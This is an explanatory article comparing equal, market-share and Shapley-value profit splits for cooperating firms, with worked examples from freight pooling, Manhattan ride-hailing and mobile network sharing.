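# Profit-sharing rules for cooperating firms: equal split, market-share split and the Shapley value compared

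## What cooperating firms have to divide

Profit-sharing rules determine how much each member of an alliance receives when independent firms earn money together. Carriers that load each other's parcels need such a rule, as do ride-hailing companies that match each other's passengers and banks that run a common counter. Three rules recur in cooperative game theory, the part of economics that studies what groups can achieve through binding agreements and how they might share the result. An equal split requires only the number of members, while a market-share split requires their sales figures. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, requires an estimate of what every possible subgroup could earn without the rest.

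The firms have to agree on what they are dividing before they choose a profit-sharing rule, and that decision can affect how much each firm receives more than the choice of rule does.

### Where the extra profit comes from

*A Methodological Approach For Design Of Energy Efficient Urban Logistics Systems* (2026), which models deliveries in Paris, assumes that delivery vans are 70% full on the way out and 10% full on the way back, an average of 40%. It estimates that carriers could raise this average to at most about 53% by pooling their parcels. That limit comes from a model, since no city has yet pooled its deliveries on a wide scale. The gain would come from delivering the same parcels in fewer trips.

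Pooling also shortens queues. Suppose two small insurers each employ one clerk to answer the phone, calls last five minutes on average, and each clerk is busy 80% of the time. Standard queueing formulas, which assume random arrivals and exponentially distributed call lengths, give an average wait of 20 minutes. If both clerks answer both firms' calls, the wait falls to just under nine minutes, because neither clerk sits idle while the other firm's customers wait.

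Sometimes cooperating firms save money by sharing one facility instead of each paying for its own. About 15,000 British bank branches have closed since the 1980s, according to the Independent Review's *Access to Banking Services*, a government-commissioned report. The big banks now jointly fund Cash Access UK, which runs 237 shared banking hubs. At the Didcot hub, customers of every major bank use the same counter for cash, and individual banks send their own staff on particular days, according to Cash Access UK's *Didcot (Oxfordshire)* page. *Quantifying the Benefits of Infrastructure Sharing* (2017) models the saving for two mobile operators, each with a fixed cost α and a cost β per unit of traffic. When they share a network, they pay the lower α once and the lower β on all traffic. In the same model, the pair earns still more if it may charge a monopoly price, so the extra profit from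 cooperating need not come only from lower costs.

Ride-hailing firms can gain from cooperation by matching passengers better. Two passengers can share a car only if they are going roughly the same way at roughly the same time, and many suitable pairs go unmatched when platforms keep their requests separate. Dong, Ventura and Gayah (2025), in *Profit-Aware Graph Framework for Cross-Platform Ride-Sharing*, simulated one day of 4,235 shared-trip requests in Manhattan, spread over two platforms. Matching passengers only within each platform raised the platforms' profits by 4.4% and 3.6% over a market with no shared rides. Pooling all the requests raised them by 5.6% and 5.4%. Each platform could therefore get most of the benefit of sharing alone, and cooperation added between one and two percentage points. The gain can be larger in other settings. *Optimization models for fair horizontal collaboration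 in demand-responsive transportation* (2021) found savings of up to 30% for shared-taxi companies that serve each other's customers.

### Joint profit, surplus and coalition value

The *joint profit* is what all the cooperating firms earn together, and a firm's *stand-alone profit* is what it would earn without the cooperation. The *surplus*, or gain from cooperating, is the joint profit minus the sum of the stand-alone profits. In the Manhattan simulation, only those one or two percentage points are surplus.

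With more than two firms, smaller alliances are also possible. A *coalition* is any group of the firms, from one firm to all of them, and its *coalition value* is what its members could earn together without the other firms. *The Harsanyi Value* (Hart, 1994) gives the usual formal version, with a set N of players and a function v that assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S, where v = 0 for the empty coalition. A firm's *marginal contribution* to a coalition is how much the coalition's value rises when the firm joins.

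Alliances that save money rather than earn it fit the same scheme. Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, defines the value of a coalition as what its members would spend separately minus what they spend together. In one of his examples, a lecturer's hosts in New York, Boston and Chicago would pay $120, $180 and $420 for separate trips, or $720 in total. A single round trip covering all three cities costs $540, so the surplus is $180. New York and Boston could save $120 as a pair, Boston and Chicago $90, and New York and Chicago $60.

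The surplus cannot be negative if members can keep working separately within the alliance whenever that is cheaper. An alliance with high running costs of its own can break this assumption, leaving no surplus to share.

The three rules are short to state:

- An *equal split* gives each firm the same amount.
- A *market-share split* gives each firm a part proportional to its share of customers or sales.
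- The *Shapley value* gives each firm its marginal contribution, averaged over all the orders in which the firms could join.

The equal split and the market-share split can each be applied to the firms' whole joint profit, or only to the surplus left after every member keeps its stand-alone profit. Published definitions often use the joint profit. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) defines equal division as the same share of the whole group's worth for everyone, and *Stable allocations for choice-based collaborative price setting* (2021) divides the joint profit in proportion to the members' initial market shares.

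### Two firms with 10 to divide

Firm A would earn 6 on its own and Firm B would earn 2. Together they earn 10, so the surplus is 2. A has 60% of the customers and B has 40%.

| Rule | What it divides | A receives | B receives | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | – | 6 | 2 | – | – |
| Equal split | joint profit | 5 | 5 | −1 | +3 |
| Market-share split | joint profit | 6 | 4 | 0 | +2 |
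| Equal split | surplus | 7 | 3 | +1 | +1 |
| Market-share split | surplus | 7.2 | 2.8 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| Shapley value | – | 7 | 3 | +1 | +1 |

If the firms split the joint profit equally, A earns 1 less than it would alone. If they split it by market share, A gains nothing from cooperating, and would lose if its market share were one percentage point lower. Dividing the surplus instead of the joint profit moves 2 from B to A under the equal split and 1.2 under the market-share split. Switching between the two rules when dividing the surplus moves only 0.2.

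A split of the joint profit leaves a firm worse off than going alone whenever its fraction is smaller than its stand-alone profit divided by the joint profit. For A, that threshold is 6/10. A split of the surplus leaves no firm worse off, provided that the surplus is positive and no firm's fraction is negative. Young makes the same complaint about formulas that allocate costs by customers, revenue or usage, which take almost no account of why anyone would accept a charge above the cost of going alone.

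The choice of base, joint profit or surplus, makes no difference only when the firms share in proportion to stand-alone profit. A has three quarters of the stand-alone total, so it gets 7.5 either as three quarters of the joint profit or as its own 6 plus three quarters of the surplus. The base matters for market share because A has 60% of the customers but 75% of the stand-alone profit.

The same arithmetic can prevent a single shared taxi ride. Suppose fares are those in Dong and colleagues' simulation, $4 a mile plus a $2 base fare, with no sharing discount, and the driver gets half the fare on an ordinary trip. Served separately, a passenger travelling five miles would earn Platform 0 a profit of $11, and a passenger travelling one mile of the same route would earn Platform 1 $3. If one car carries both, the driver gets $10 for the five miles and the platforms keep $18 of the $28 in fares,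 $4 more than they would make separately. An equal split of the $18 gives Platform 0 $9, and a split by the simulated market shares of 58% and 42% gives it $10.44, both less than the $11 it would make alone. In the simulation, a cross-platform match goes ahead only if both platforms do at least as well as they would alone, so neither split allows the ride. Splitting the $4 surplus equally gives the platforms $13 and $5, so the ride goes ahead.

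### Why the Shapley value gives 7 and 3

Two firms can join in only two orders. If A joins first, it brings 6 and B then adds 4. If B joins first, it brings 2 and A then adds 8. A's average contribution is 7 and B's is 3.

The agreement with the equal split of the surplus is no accident of the numbers. A's average of v(A) and v(A,B) − v(B) rearranges to

v(A) + ½ [v(A,B) − v(A) − v(B)],

which is A's stand-alone profit plus half the surplus. So with two firms the Shapley value is always an equal split of the surplus, whatever the firms' sizes. It also answers the question of the base by itself, since each firm's stand-alone profit enters as its contribution when it joins first.

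Dong and colleagues report that their Shapley scheme beat the equal and market-share schemes on share rates, mileage and profit. They applied the other two schemes to the joint profit, so they found that dividing the surplus works better than dividing the joint profit. With two platforms, an equal split of the surplus is the same division as the Shapley value, so it would have scored exactly as well.

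The Yale professor Barry Nalebuff argues that two cooperating firms should split the gain equally, even if one has three times the other's stand-alone profit or more of the customers, because neither can create any of the gain without the other. *A kinder, gentler deal*, a strategy+business review of his book *Split the Pie* (2022), explains this with a pizza. Alice and Bob can have 12 slices if they agree on how to share them; otherwise Alice gets four and Bob two. Agreement creates six extra slices, so each takes three, and Alice ends up with seven and Bob with five. Alice's better fallback already accounts for her first four slices and gives her no further claim on the six.

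Nalebuff used the idea when Coca-Cola wanted to buy Honest Tea, the company he had co-founded. Coca-Cola took a minority stake in 2008 with an option on the rest after three years, and it did not want to pay a higher price for growth that its own trucks had produced. The two sides settled on a multiple of the sales Honest Tea could expect without Coca-Cola, plus half that multiple on any sales above that level. Firms don't have to accept this argument, though. Nestlé, an earlier bidder, cut its offer sharply once headquarters saw a price that included the value of the deal. A large firm that can more easily walk away may insist on the 7.2.

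With three members, an equal split of the surplus and the Shapley value can differ, because the Shapley value takes into account what each pair could save on its own and the equal split does not. In the lecturer's example of three hosts, an equal split of the $180 gives each a saving of $60. The Shapley value gives New York $60, Boston $75 and Chicago $45, because Boston belongs to the two pairs that save the most and Chicago to the two that save the least.

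The gap between the equal split of the surplus and the Shapley value widens as members join. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) compares the equal split of the surplus with points on a line from the Shapley value, at 0, to the equal split of the joint profit, at 1. The nearest point is 0 for two members, 0.2 for three, about 0.38 for four and about 0.53 for five, and it approaches 1 as the number of members grows. In large alliances, the equal split of the surplus is therefore generally much closer to the equal split of the joint profit than to the Shapley value.

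For alliances of three or more firms, equal split, market-share split and the Shapley value are three different rules. *Quantifying the uneven efficiency benefits of ridesharing market integration* (2023), a study of competing ride-hailing companies, argues that a fair scheme should consider market shares, individual benefits and individual contributions, and chooses the Shapley value. It measures each alliance's value by the additional vehicle hours the alliance saves, so the value being divided is already a surplus. Market share therefore affects a firm's portion only to the extent that a larger firm's customers produce larger savings.

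### Moving the money

All of this assumes that a contract binds the firms and that they can pass profit to one another freely, which game theorists call *transferable utility*. If A and B serve their pooled customers and each ends the year with 5 in its account, B must pay A 2 to reach a split of 7 and 3. *Partial Server Pooling in Redundancy Systems* (2019) studies service providers that cannot make such payments. Each provider will pool its servers only if its own customers get better service, however much the others would gain. The shared-taxi study handles a similar difficulty by limiting how many customers the companies may exchange, so that small companies are not left with too few. The limit reduces the total saving only slightly.

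When firms can pay each other, the payments usually fall due after the customers have been served. B already has its 5 by then, so unless a court would make B hand over the 2, A has little reason to send B any customers.

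## Estimating what each group of firms could earn

A binding contract must still state how much each firm receives, and the firms' accounts provide only part of the information needed. After a year of cooperation, the accounts show the joint profit, but the firms must estimate what each would have earned alone because they cannot observe the same year without cooperation.

The rules differ in how many estimates they require. Splitting the joint profit equally or by market share requires none. Splitting the surplus requires an estimate of each member's stand-alone profit. The Shapley value requires an estimate of what every possible coalition could earn, and so does checking that no group of members would do better by leaving. Each firm is either in a coalition or out of it, so n firms can form 2^n − 1 coalitions, not counting the empty one. Three firms can form 7 and ten can form 1,023.

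### A trustee's formula

Competitors rarely want to show each other the figures behind these estimates. In freight transport, they can use a *trustee*, a neutral third party that collects the firms' data and calculates each firm's share. According to Cruijssen's *Cross-chain collaboration in logistics*, at the start of an alliance each company sends its data only to the trustee, who works out whether cooperation would pay and keeps the details from the other companies. Most trustees are specialised consultants, but a lawyer or a trade association can also do the work.

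ArgusI's *Shapley Value* (2010) gives the calculation for a trustee serving a group of shippers, meaning companies with goods to send. The value of a coalition S is

v(S) = (1 − p) × max(sum of members' old costs − C(S), 0).

A member's old cost is what it spent on transport when it made its own arrangements. C(S) is what one logistics company would spend to carry all the members' orders together. The trustee keeps a fraction p of the savings as its fee, and the shippers agree on p in advance.

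Suppose two shippers spend 100 and 80 separately, and a logistics company can carry everything for 150. They save 30, and after a fee of 10% of the savings, the coalition's value is 27. If carrying everything together cost 190, the formula would give −9 without its floor at zero. ArgusI includes the floor because shippers who would lose money by cooperating will keep shipping separately, at no extra cost.

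A percentage fee reduces every coalition's value by the same factor, so it doesn't change anyone's share relative to the others, but a fixed fee would. In the example of the lecturer with three hosts, a fixed fee of $70 for any group that cooperates would cut the saving of New York and Boston from $120 to $50 and eliminate the $60 saving of New York and Chicago.

The formula can also give a value to a single shipper. If a shipper used to spend 100 and the logistics company can carry its goods for 95, that shipper has a value of 5 on its own, before the fee. It could have saved this amount without partners by changing haulier, so the 5 belongs to its baseline, not the surplus.

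The floor only changes the value of coalitions that would lose money. Suppose A and B can save 50 together, but the saving drops to 30 when C joins because C's customers are far away. The formula gives the three a value of 30, although they would save 50 if C worked alone. Cruijssen notes that a group in this position will want to ask such a member to leave. A trustee can deal with the problem by giving each coalition the value of its best arrangement, including arrangements in which some members work alone.

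ArgusI's subtraction had already appeared in an academic paper, *Insinking* (Cruijssen, Borm and colleagues, 2005), which defines the gain as the shippers' present costs minus the cost of serving them all together. In its scheme, the logistics company picks the shippers, calculates the gain and offers each shipper its own tariff. This saves the cost of a trustee but leaves the calculation to a party that profits from the result, so Cruijssen and colleagues want the logistics company to open its cost structure to the shippers.

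### Three ride-hailing firms in Manhattan

*Quantifying the uneven efficiency benefits of ridesharing market integration* estimates all seven coalition values for Uber, Lyft and Via, using the 211,535 trips they carried in Manhattan on 15 May 2019. The study builds a network of trips, linking two trips if one car could serve both within a 300-second limit. It then pairs linked trips, using each at most once, to save as much vehicle time as possible compared with a separate car for every trip. Pairing only Uber's trips gives Uber's stand-alone value, and pairing trips from Uber and Lyft combined gives the value of the Uber–Lyft coalition.

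| Coalition | Vehicle-hours saved | Members' separate savings | Gain from pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 13,865.1 | 13,865.1 | – |
| Lyft | 2,909.0 | 2,909.0 | – |
| Via | 2,865.1 | 2,865.1 | – |
| Uber and Lyft | 18,150.0 | 16,774.1 | 1,375.9 |
| Uber and Via | 17,897.5 | 16,730.2 | 1,167.3 |
| Lyft and Via | 6,593.4 | 5,774.1 | 819.3 |
| All three | 22,246.4 | 19,639.2 | 2,607.2 |

The surplus is 2,607.2 hours, 13.3% more than the firms could save separately. Pooling cannot reduce the savings in this calculation, because each firm can still pair its own passengers as before. Lyft and Via gain the most in proportion to their separate savings, adding 14% when they pool with each other, while Uber and Lyft add 8%. A passenger on a small platform is less likely to find someone going the same way.

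The firms have to convert these savings into money before dividing them. The simplest conversion counts each hour saved as one unit of money, so the surplus is 2,607.2 units. That would be exact if all three firms paid drivers the same hourly rate and gave no discount for sharing. Dong and colleagues measure profit directly, as fares minus driver pay, which can give a different result. In the earlier example of a five-mile and a one-mile passenger, sharing a car saves a mile of driving and raises the platforms' profit from $14 to $18. If the platforms take 20% off the mileage charge to persuade both passengers to share, fares fall by $4.80 and the profit drops to $13.20, which is less than they would earn from two separate trips, even though the shared ride still saves a mile.

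*Quantifying the uneven efficiency benefits of ridesharing market integration* gives inconsistent market shares. It states that Uber had 68.1% of the trips, Lyft 18.3% and Via 13.6%, but its trip counts put Via ahead of Lyft. The stated shares are probably right, because the text also describes Via as the firm with the fewest trips. The counts for Lyft and Via may have been swapped because NYC TLC, New York's taxi regulator, numbers the licences in the order Juno, Uber, Via, Lyft, and someone listed the counts in that order under the headings Uber, Lyft and Via. This is only a guess, and no corrected version exists to confirm it, since the study has appeared only as a preprint.

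The hours saved don't show whether Lyft or Via had more trips either. The two firms save almost the same number of hours, so whichever had fewer trips saved about six minutes per trip and the other about four and a half. The stated shares are the better choice for a market-share split, but if they are swapped, 4.7% of whatever the firms divide by market share goes to the wrong firm. That is about 123 units if they divide the surplus and about 1,046 if they divide the joint profit.

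### Disputes over the baseline

The Manhattan baselines assume that each firm already matches its own passengers as well as possible. Together, the three firms save an average of 6.3 minutes per trip over all the day's trips, which is possible only if most passengers share a car. The Manhattan day that Dong and colleagues simulated had only a few thousand requests for shared trips.

Suppose the firms agree to pool their passengers perfectly but have so far found only half of the matches available on their own platforms. If they use their actual savings as baselines, the stand-alone total falls from 19,639.2 to 9,819.6 and the surplus rises from 2,607.2 to 12,426.8. With an equal split of the surplus, Uber would prefer the higher baselines and the two smaller firms the lower ones. Either choice is defensible, because the higher baselines are what each firm could save alone and the lower ones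 are what it has saved so far.

A baseline drawn from past results also goes out of date. Coca-Cola and Honest Tea had to agree on how much Honest Tea could have expected to sell without Coca-Cola's trucks, and a firm that was growing before the alliance will want its baseline to grow too.

Firms can also misstate their baselines on purpose. In the earlier example of two firms with 10 to divide, A would earn 6 alone and receives 7 under an equal split of the surplus. If A convinces B that it would earn 7 alone, the surplus appears to be 1 and A receives 7.5, so A gains half of the amount it overstated.

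Firms in a cost-saving alliance have an incentive to understate their old costs. For example, two shippers that used to spend 100 and 80 can now send everything for 150, ignoring the trustee's fee. If they share the saving equally, they pay 85 and 65. If the larger shipper reports an old cost of 90, the saving appears to be 20, and it pays 80 while its honest partner pays 70. *A survey on obstacles and difficulties of practical implementation of horizontal collaboration* (Basso, D'Amours and colleagues) warns that data errors can raise or lower what companies receive, and therefore recommends checking the data. A trustee can compare a shipper's reported costs with its old invoices, but no invoice exists for the profit a firm would have made this year on its own.

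### Coalitions that never existed

Uber and Via have never pooled all their passengers in Manhattan while Lyft stayed out, so the 17,897.5 hours in the table come entirely from a model. The same is true of the other coalitions with more than one member. Small errors in these values matter because the surplus is a small difference between large numbers. If the model overstates the savings of all three firms together by 1%, it adds 222 hours, or 8.5% of the surplus.

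For freight, each coalition value requires its own plan of routes for all the members' orders. Planning software usually finds a good plan without proving that it is the best one. Large sets of orders are harder to plan well than small ones, so the gap between the plan found and the best plan can grow with the coalition. If it does, the trustee underestimates the whole alliance's savings relative to those of smaller groups, and leaving looks more attractive to members than it is.

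Cruijssen and colleagues report that Flemish logistics companies rated nine possible obstacles to cooperation on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The companies gave 3.54 to the statement that the benefits are hard to determine beforehand and 4.00 to the difficulty of finding a reliable party to coordinate the cooperation.

### Getting the data

Anyone can attempt the Manhattan calculation because New York collects and publishes the ride-hailing firms' trip records. Freight companies have no such public record. Cruijssen lists the data that Logistar, a European research project, needed from each company to judge whether it would be a good partner. At minimum, the project needed the origin, destination, date, size and mode of transport of each shipment in the most recent full year, and the name of the customer receiving it. A competitor could learn from these records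 who a firm's customers are and how much they buy. The cost of each shipment was optional, partly because the project could often work it out from the price lists in the company's transport contracts.

Logistar and two other European projects, CO3 and Nextrust, worked hard to collect such data and did not always succeed. Cruijssen adds that better data-mining tools have made companies less willing to share, since the data are now worth more. Sending the data to a trustee keeps them from competitors and helps with competition law, which may forbid rivals from exchanging such information directly.

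A trustee can be hard to replace. Basso and colleagues describe eight Swedish forestry companies that could have saved up to 14.2% by planning their transport together. The eight never carried out the full scheme, but three of them tried it successfully for a short time with a research organisation that had no stake in any of them. The three-company scheme ended when they could not find a new independent partner. Some of the companies went on cooperating in pairs, for smaller savings. Two companies that exchange equal volumes of wood do not need to pay each other, so a neutral party has much less to calculate.

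Basso and colleagues mention work on cryptographic methods that would let rival trucking companies cooperate without a neutral broker while revealing as little data as possible. These methods don't stop a company from entering false figures.

### What the other firms do

In the Manhattan table, each passenger's choice of platform is fixed, so Uber saves the same 13,865.1 hours on its own whether or not Lyft and Via pool their passengers. In a real market, some of Uber's passengers might switch if Lyft and Via offered quicker matches, and Uber would then earn less alone.

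*Quantifying the Benefits of Infrastructure Sharing* gives an example with two mobile operators. Operator 1 has a fixed cost of $50 million and pays $2.5 million for each petabyte (a million gigabytes) of traffic. Operator 2 has a fixed cost of $100 million but pays $2 million per petabyte. If they share a network and charge a monopoly price, they earn $400 million together.

To divide the $400 million, the operators need to know what each would earn without the other, which depends on what the other does. If the rival stayed out of the market, operator 1 would earn $376 million and operator 2 $350 million. If both built their own networks and competed, the price would fall to $3.75 million per petabyte, from the $10 million or more that a monopolist would charge, and operator 1 would earn $50 million and operator 2 $96 million. Either operator could also build so much capacity that the other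 gave up. Operator 1 would earn $254 million this way and operator 2 $271 million, but if both tried it, both would lose money.

The Shapley value for two firms gives each its stand-alone profit plus half the surplus, so each assumption leads to a different division of the same $400 million:

| What happens without cooperation ($ million) | Operator 1 alone | Operator 2 alone | Surplus | Operator 1 receives | Operator 2 receives |
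|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | 376 | 350 | −326 | 213 | 187 |
| Each could drive the rival out | 254 | 271 | −125 | 191.5 | 208.5 |
| Both compete | 50 | 96 | 254 | 177 | 223 |

Operator 1 receives more than operator 2 if the calculation assumes the rival is absent, and less if it assumes the two compete. A monopolist sells little traffic at a high price, so operator 1 has the advantage because its fixed cost is low. Competing operators sell much more traffic at a low price, which favors operator 2 because its cost per petabyte is lower.

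The surplus is negative when each operator assumes that the other stays out, because the two monopoly profits add up to $726 million and the operators cannot both have a monopoly. According to the study, this assumption still suits a rural area where a late entrant would probably build nothing unless it could share. The assumption of competition suits a city where both operators would feel compelled to build. An operator that serves both kinds of area might need two sets of baselines.

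The study also considers a regulator that caps the shared network's price at the competitive level of $3.75 million. The operators then earn $286 million together, and the Shapley value gives operator 1 $120 million and operator 2 $166 million. With the cap, the split no longer depends on whether each operator is assumed to serve the whole market alone at the capped price or to compete with the other. Operator 2 would earn $46 million more than operator 1 under either assumption, and for two firms the Shapley value depends only on the joint profit and that difference.

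With three or more firms, a group's profit can also depend on how the outsiders group themselves. Uber's stand-alone profit, for example, could differ depending on whether Lyft and Via worked separately or cooperated. Game theorists call a list that includes all these cases a *partition function*. It has 10 entries instead of 7 for three firms, and 562,595 instead of 1,023 for ten firms. Ten firms would therefore have to agree on one assumption about how outsiders group themselves before their trustee could start work.

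## Splitting equally or by market share

Firms that split profits equally or by market share can skip most of this work, because neither rule depends on what intermediate coalitions would earn, such as Uber and Lyft without Via.

### The four calculations

Let v(N) be the joint profit of n firms, G their surplus, v(i) the stand-alone profit of firm i, and s(i) its market share, written as a fraction so that all the shares add up to 1. Firm i receives:

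| Rule | Dividing the joint profit | Dividing the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | v(N) / n | v(i) + G / n |
| Market-share split | s(i) × v(N) | v(i) + s(i) × G |

In Manhattan, v(N) is 22,246.4 units and G is 2,607.2, where each vehicle-hour saved counts as one unit. The market shares are 68.1% for Uber, 18.3% for Lyft and 13.6% for Via. The next table shows what each firm receives, with its gain or loss relative to its stand-alone profit in brackets.

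| Rule | What it divides | Uber | Lyft | Via |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | joint profit | 7,415.5 (−6,449.6) | 7,415.5 (+4,506.5) | 7,415.5 (+4,550.4) |
| Equal split | surplus | 14,734.2 (+869.1) | 3,778.1 (+869.1) | 3,734.2 (+869.1) |
| Market-share split | joint profit | 15,149.8 (+1,284.7) | 4,071.1 (+1,162.1) | 3,025.5 (+160.4) |
| Market-share split | surplus | 15,640.6 (+1,775.5) | 3,386.1 (+477.1) | 3,219.7 (+354.6) |

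Under an equal split of the joint profit, Uber would lose almost half of what it would earn alone. It could accept the split only if the three firms together earned at least 41,595.3, three times Uber's stand-alone profit of 13,865.1. That is more than twice the sum of their stand-alone profits, but pooling increases that sum by only 13.3%.

The same rule would suit Lyft and Via if they cooperated without Uber. Each would receive half of 6,593.4, a gain of 387.7 for Lyft and 431.6 for Via. Splitting their surplus equally would give each a similar gain of 409.7, so two firms this similar could split the total without having to agree on baselines.

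When the three firms split the joint profit by market share, all of them gain, but Lyft gains seven times as much as Via with only a third more trips. Rearranging the formula shows why. If p(i) is firm i's part of the total stand-alone profit, its gain is

s(i) × G + [s(i) − p(i)] × (sum of the stand-alone profits).

Lyft has 18.3% of the trips but only 14.8% of the stand-alone profit. When total profit is split by market share, this 3.5-point difference, applied to a stand-alone total of 19,639.2, adds 685.0 to the 477.1 that Lyft would gain if only the surplus were split that way. The same effect takes 490.8 from Uber and 194.2 from Via, whose shares of the trips are smaller than their shares of the stand-alone profit. Because the stand-alone total is more than seven times the surplus, a small mismatch between market share and profitability can cancel a firm's whole gain. If the published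 market shares of Lyft and Via have been swapped, Via gains 1,206.0 and Lyft 116.5.

Firms can also apply an equal split to each ride, as *Quantifying the uneven efficiency benefits of ridesharing market integration* does to measure each firm's benefit. A firm keeps the whole saving when both passengers are its own, and half when the other passenger is a competitor's. Under this rule, Uber's savings rise by 5.5%, or about 760 units, somewhat less than it would gain from an equal split of the surplus.

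To split the savings equally, the firms need only a log of rides, with no estimate of what each would have saved alone. But a firm can be worse off than it would be alone. Suppose two Uber passengers would save 10 minutes of driving by sharing a car, while pairing each of them with a Lyft passenger would save 6 minutes per ride. The alliance would choose the two mixed rides because they save 12 minutes in total, but Uber's half is only 6 minutes, down from the 10 it would save alone.

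### The case for splitting equally

An equal split of the joint profit gives members little to argue about or falsify. They can manipulate only the number of members. If Uber joined as two subsidiaries, each of the four members would receive 5,561.6, and Uber would collect 11,123.2 instead of 7,415.5. A contract can prevent this by naming the members and counting companies with the same owner as one.

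Castañeda Álvarez (2021), in *Coalition Formation with Heterogeneous Agents*, gives similar reasons why equal sharing is popular among law partners, fishing crews and co-authors. It saves them from having to design a more complicated scheme, and it may keep them from lobbying for a bigger share.

Bartling and von Siemens (2010), in *Equal Sharing Rules in Partnerships*, give a different argument for equal sharing. In their model, partners dislike earning more or less than one another, so only equal sharing gives them the strongest incentive to work. This argument probably applies better to a small practice of doctors or lawyers than to companies whose shareholders hardly know who the partners are.

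Dividing only the surplus removes much of the simplicity, because the firms can again dispute baselines. In the earlier two-firm example, A kept half of the amount by which it overstated its baseline. With n members and an equal split, a firm keeps 1 − 1/n of the overstatement, or two thirds with three members, because it bears only 1/n of the resulting reduction in the measured surplus.

Under a market-share split of the surplus, a firm keeps 1 − s(i) of any overstatement, so the smallest member has the strongest incentive to overstate. Via would keep 86.4 of every 100 it overstated, and Uber would keep 31.9.

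An equal split of the surplus takes one subtraction and one payment when the baselines are clear. According to *Game—How to Share the Gains of Collaboration?*, a classroom exercise on gain sharing, Tupperware and Procter & Gamble combined their freight between Belgium and Greece. One company saved €200,000 a year and the other spent €40,000 more on handling, leaving a surplus of €160,000. The first paid the second €120,000 a year, which left each €80,000 better off.

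Nalebuff argues for splitting the surplus equally between two firms because neither can create any of it without the other. This argument is weaker when there are three firms. If Via left the Manhattan alliance, Uber and Lyft would still have a surplus of 1,375.9, so Via's departure would reduce the surplus by 1,231.3. Uber's departure would reduce it by 1,787.9. Some surplus would remain whichever firm left, but an equal split still gives each firm 869.1.

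### Why equal sharing keeps groups small

An equal split of the joint profit also affects which firms cooperate in the first place. Farrell and Scotchmer (1988), in *Partnerships*, study groups that form freely and must divide their output equally. Castañeda Álvarez sets out their model. Each member i has an ability x(i), and a group of n members produces

t(n) × (sum of the members' abilities),

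where t(n) rises with the size of the group. Each member therefore receives t(n) times the group's average ability. A new member raises t(n), but one weaker than the others lowers the average, and the others admit it only if the first effect is larger.

Suppose four firms would earn 10, 9, 4 and 3 on their own. Each partner makes a firm 20% more productive, so two firms together earn 1.2 times the sum of their stand-alone profits, three earn 1.4 times and all four earn 1.6 times.

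| Group | Joint profit | Each member receives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 alone | 10 | 10 |
| 10 and 9 | 22.8 | 11.4 |
| 10, 9 and 4 | 32.2 | 10.7 |
| All four | 41.6 | 10.4 |
| 4 and 3 | 8.4 | 4.2 |

The two strong firms do best as a pair. If they admitted the firm with 4, the joint profit would rise by 9.4, far more than that firm could earn alone, but each strong firm would receive 0.7 less. So they refuse, and the two weaker firms form a second pair. The four firms then earn 31.2 in total, a quarter less than the 41.6 they could earn together.

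Farrell and Scotchmer prove that a stable arrangement of this kind always exists and that there is normally only one. Under equal sharing, all members of a group receive the same amount, so they agree on how good the group is. The group with the highest amount per member forms first, because none of its members can do better elsewhere. The best group among the remaining firms forms next, and so on until none are left. This sorts the firms into ranked groups, each made up of firms of similar strength. If ability is spread evenly across the population, the stronger groups are also larger, because a given difference in ability matters less when the average is high.

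The sharing rule causes the loss, since under the production formula the firms would produce more as a single large group. Castañeda Álvarez shows that the full group forms if members share in proportion to ability. Each firm then receives t(n) times its own ability, so a weak partner does not reduce its payoff. In the example, the four firms would receive 16, 14.4, 6.4 and 4.8, each more than in separate pairs.

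An equal split of the surplus would also keep these four together. The surplus is 15.6, so each would gain 3.9, while the two strong firms would gain only 1.9 each as a pair. This result depends on how much the extra members add. If t were 1.2 for two firms, 1.22 for three and 1.24 for four, each of the four would gain 1.56 from an equal split, and the strong firms would again prefer to stay a pair.

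The model assumes that gains depend only on the number of partners, but real gains also depend on who the partners are. The reasoning about which group forms first does not need that assumption, so it can be applied to Manhattan. Under an equal split of the joint profit, Uber would receive 9,075.0 with Lyft, 8,948.8 with Via and 7,415.5 with both, so it would stay alone with its 13,865.1. Lyft and Via would then pair up and gain 819.3 of the 2,607.2 units that all three firms could gain by cooperating.

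### Choosing a sharing key

Firms that split profit by market share must choose a *sharing key*, the quantity they use to set each member's share. It can be customers, revenue, capacity, distance or anything else they can measure for every member.

The split can depend heavily on how the platforms measure market share, as the earlier example of one shared taxi ride shows. One platform's passenger pays $22 for five miles, the other platform's passenger pays $6 for one mile, and sharing the car produces a surplus of $4. If the platforms count passengers, each gets $2. If they count revenue, they get $3.14 and $0.86, and if they count miles, they get $3.33 and $0.67.

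Each key favours a different kind of firm. Dividing by number of customers favours firms with many small customers, and dividing by revenue favours firms with high prices, even if their customers are no easier to pool. Dividing by capacity makes sense when the members mainly contribute equipment or staff. The two insurers that each provide one clerk would then receive half each, even if one insurer's customers made longer calls. But this key can also reward firms for capacity that the alliance hardly uses.

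Cruijssen and colleagues list the keys shippers use in practice, including the load, the number of orders, the number of customers served and transport costs before the cooperation. Distance appears twice because shippers can measure either the direct distance from the depot to each shop or the distance between stops on the joint route. A shop 100 kilometres from the depot and 2 kilometres from a partner's shop counts as 100 by the first measure and perhaps 2 by the second.

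Verdonck (2017) says in *Collaborative logistics from the perspective of freight transport companies* that proportional rules are popular because companies can easily understand, calculate and apply them. But a single allocation key measures only one aspect of a member's contribution.

Cruijssen and colleagues give the example of a shipper with many delivery points in one small area where its partners deliver very little. If the alliance shares its savings by number of delivery points, that shipper gets a large part of the savings while adding almost nothing to them.

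Suppose shipper A has 60 delivery points in one town, while B and C have 20 each, scattered over the same countryside. B and C can save 95 by combining their rounds. A's vans are already full and hardly ever leave the town, so adding A raises the saving only to 100. If the three share the saving by delivery points, A receives 60 and B and C receive 20 each, although B and C could have 47.5 each without A. Using orders or tonnes instead would probably make no difference, since A has the most of those too. The members would need a measure that reflects where the deliveries are.

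Defryn, Vanovermeire and colleagues (2014), in *Gain sharing in horizontal logistic collaboration*, found a milder version of the problem among three fruit and vegetable traders in Belgium. The traders share a refrigerated truck from an auction to a transport platform 250 kilometres away and divide the savings in proportion to the number of pallets each sends. In eight weeks they saved €2,068, or 16% of their transport costs. The largest trader, A, ships 61% of the pallets, many of them in full trucks that have no room for the others' pallets.

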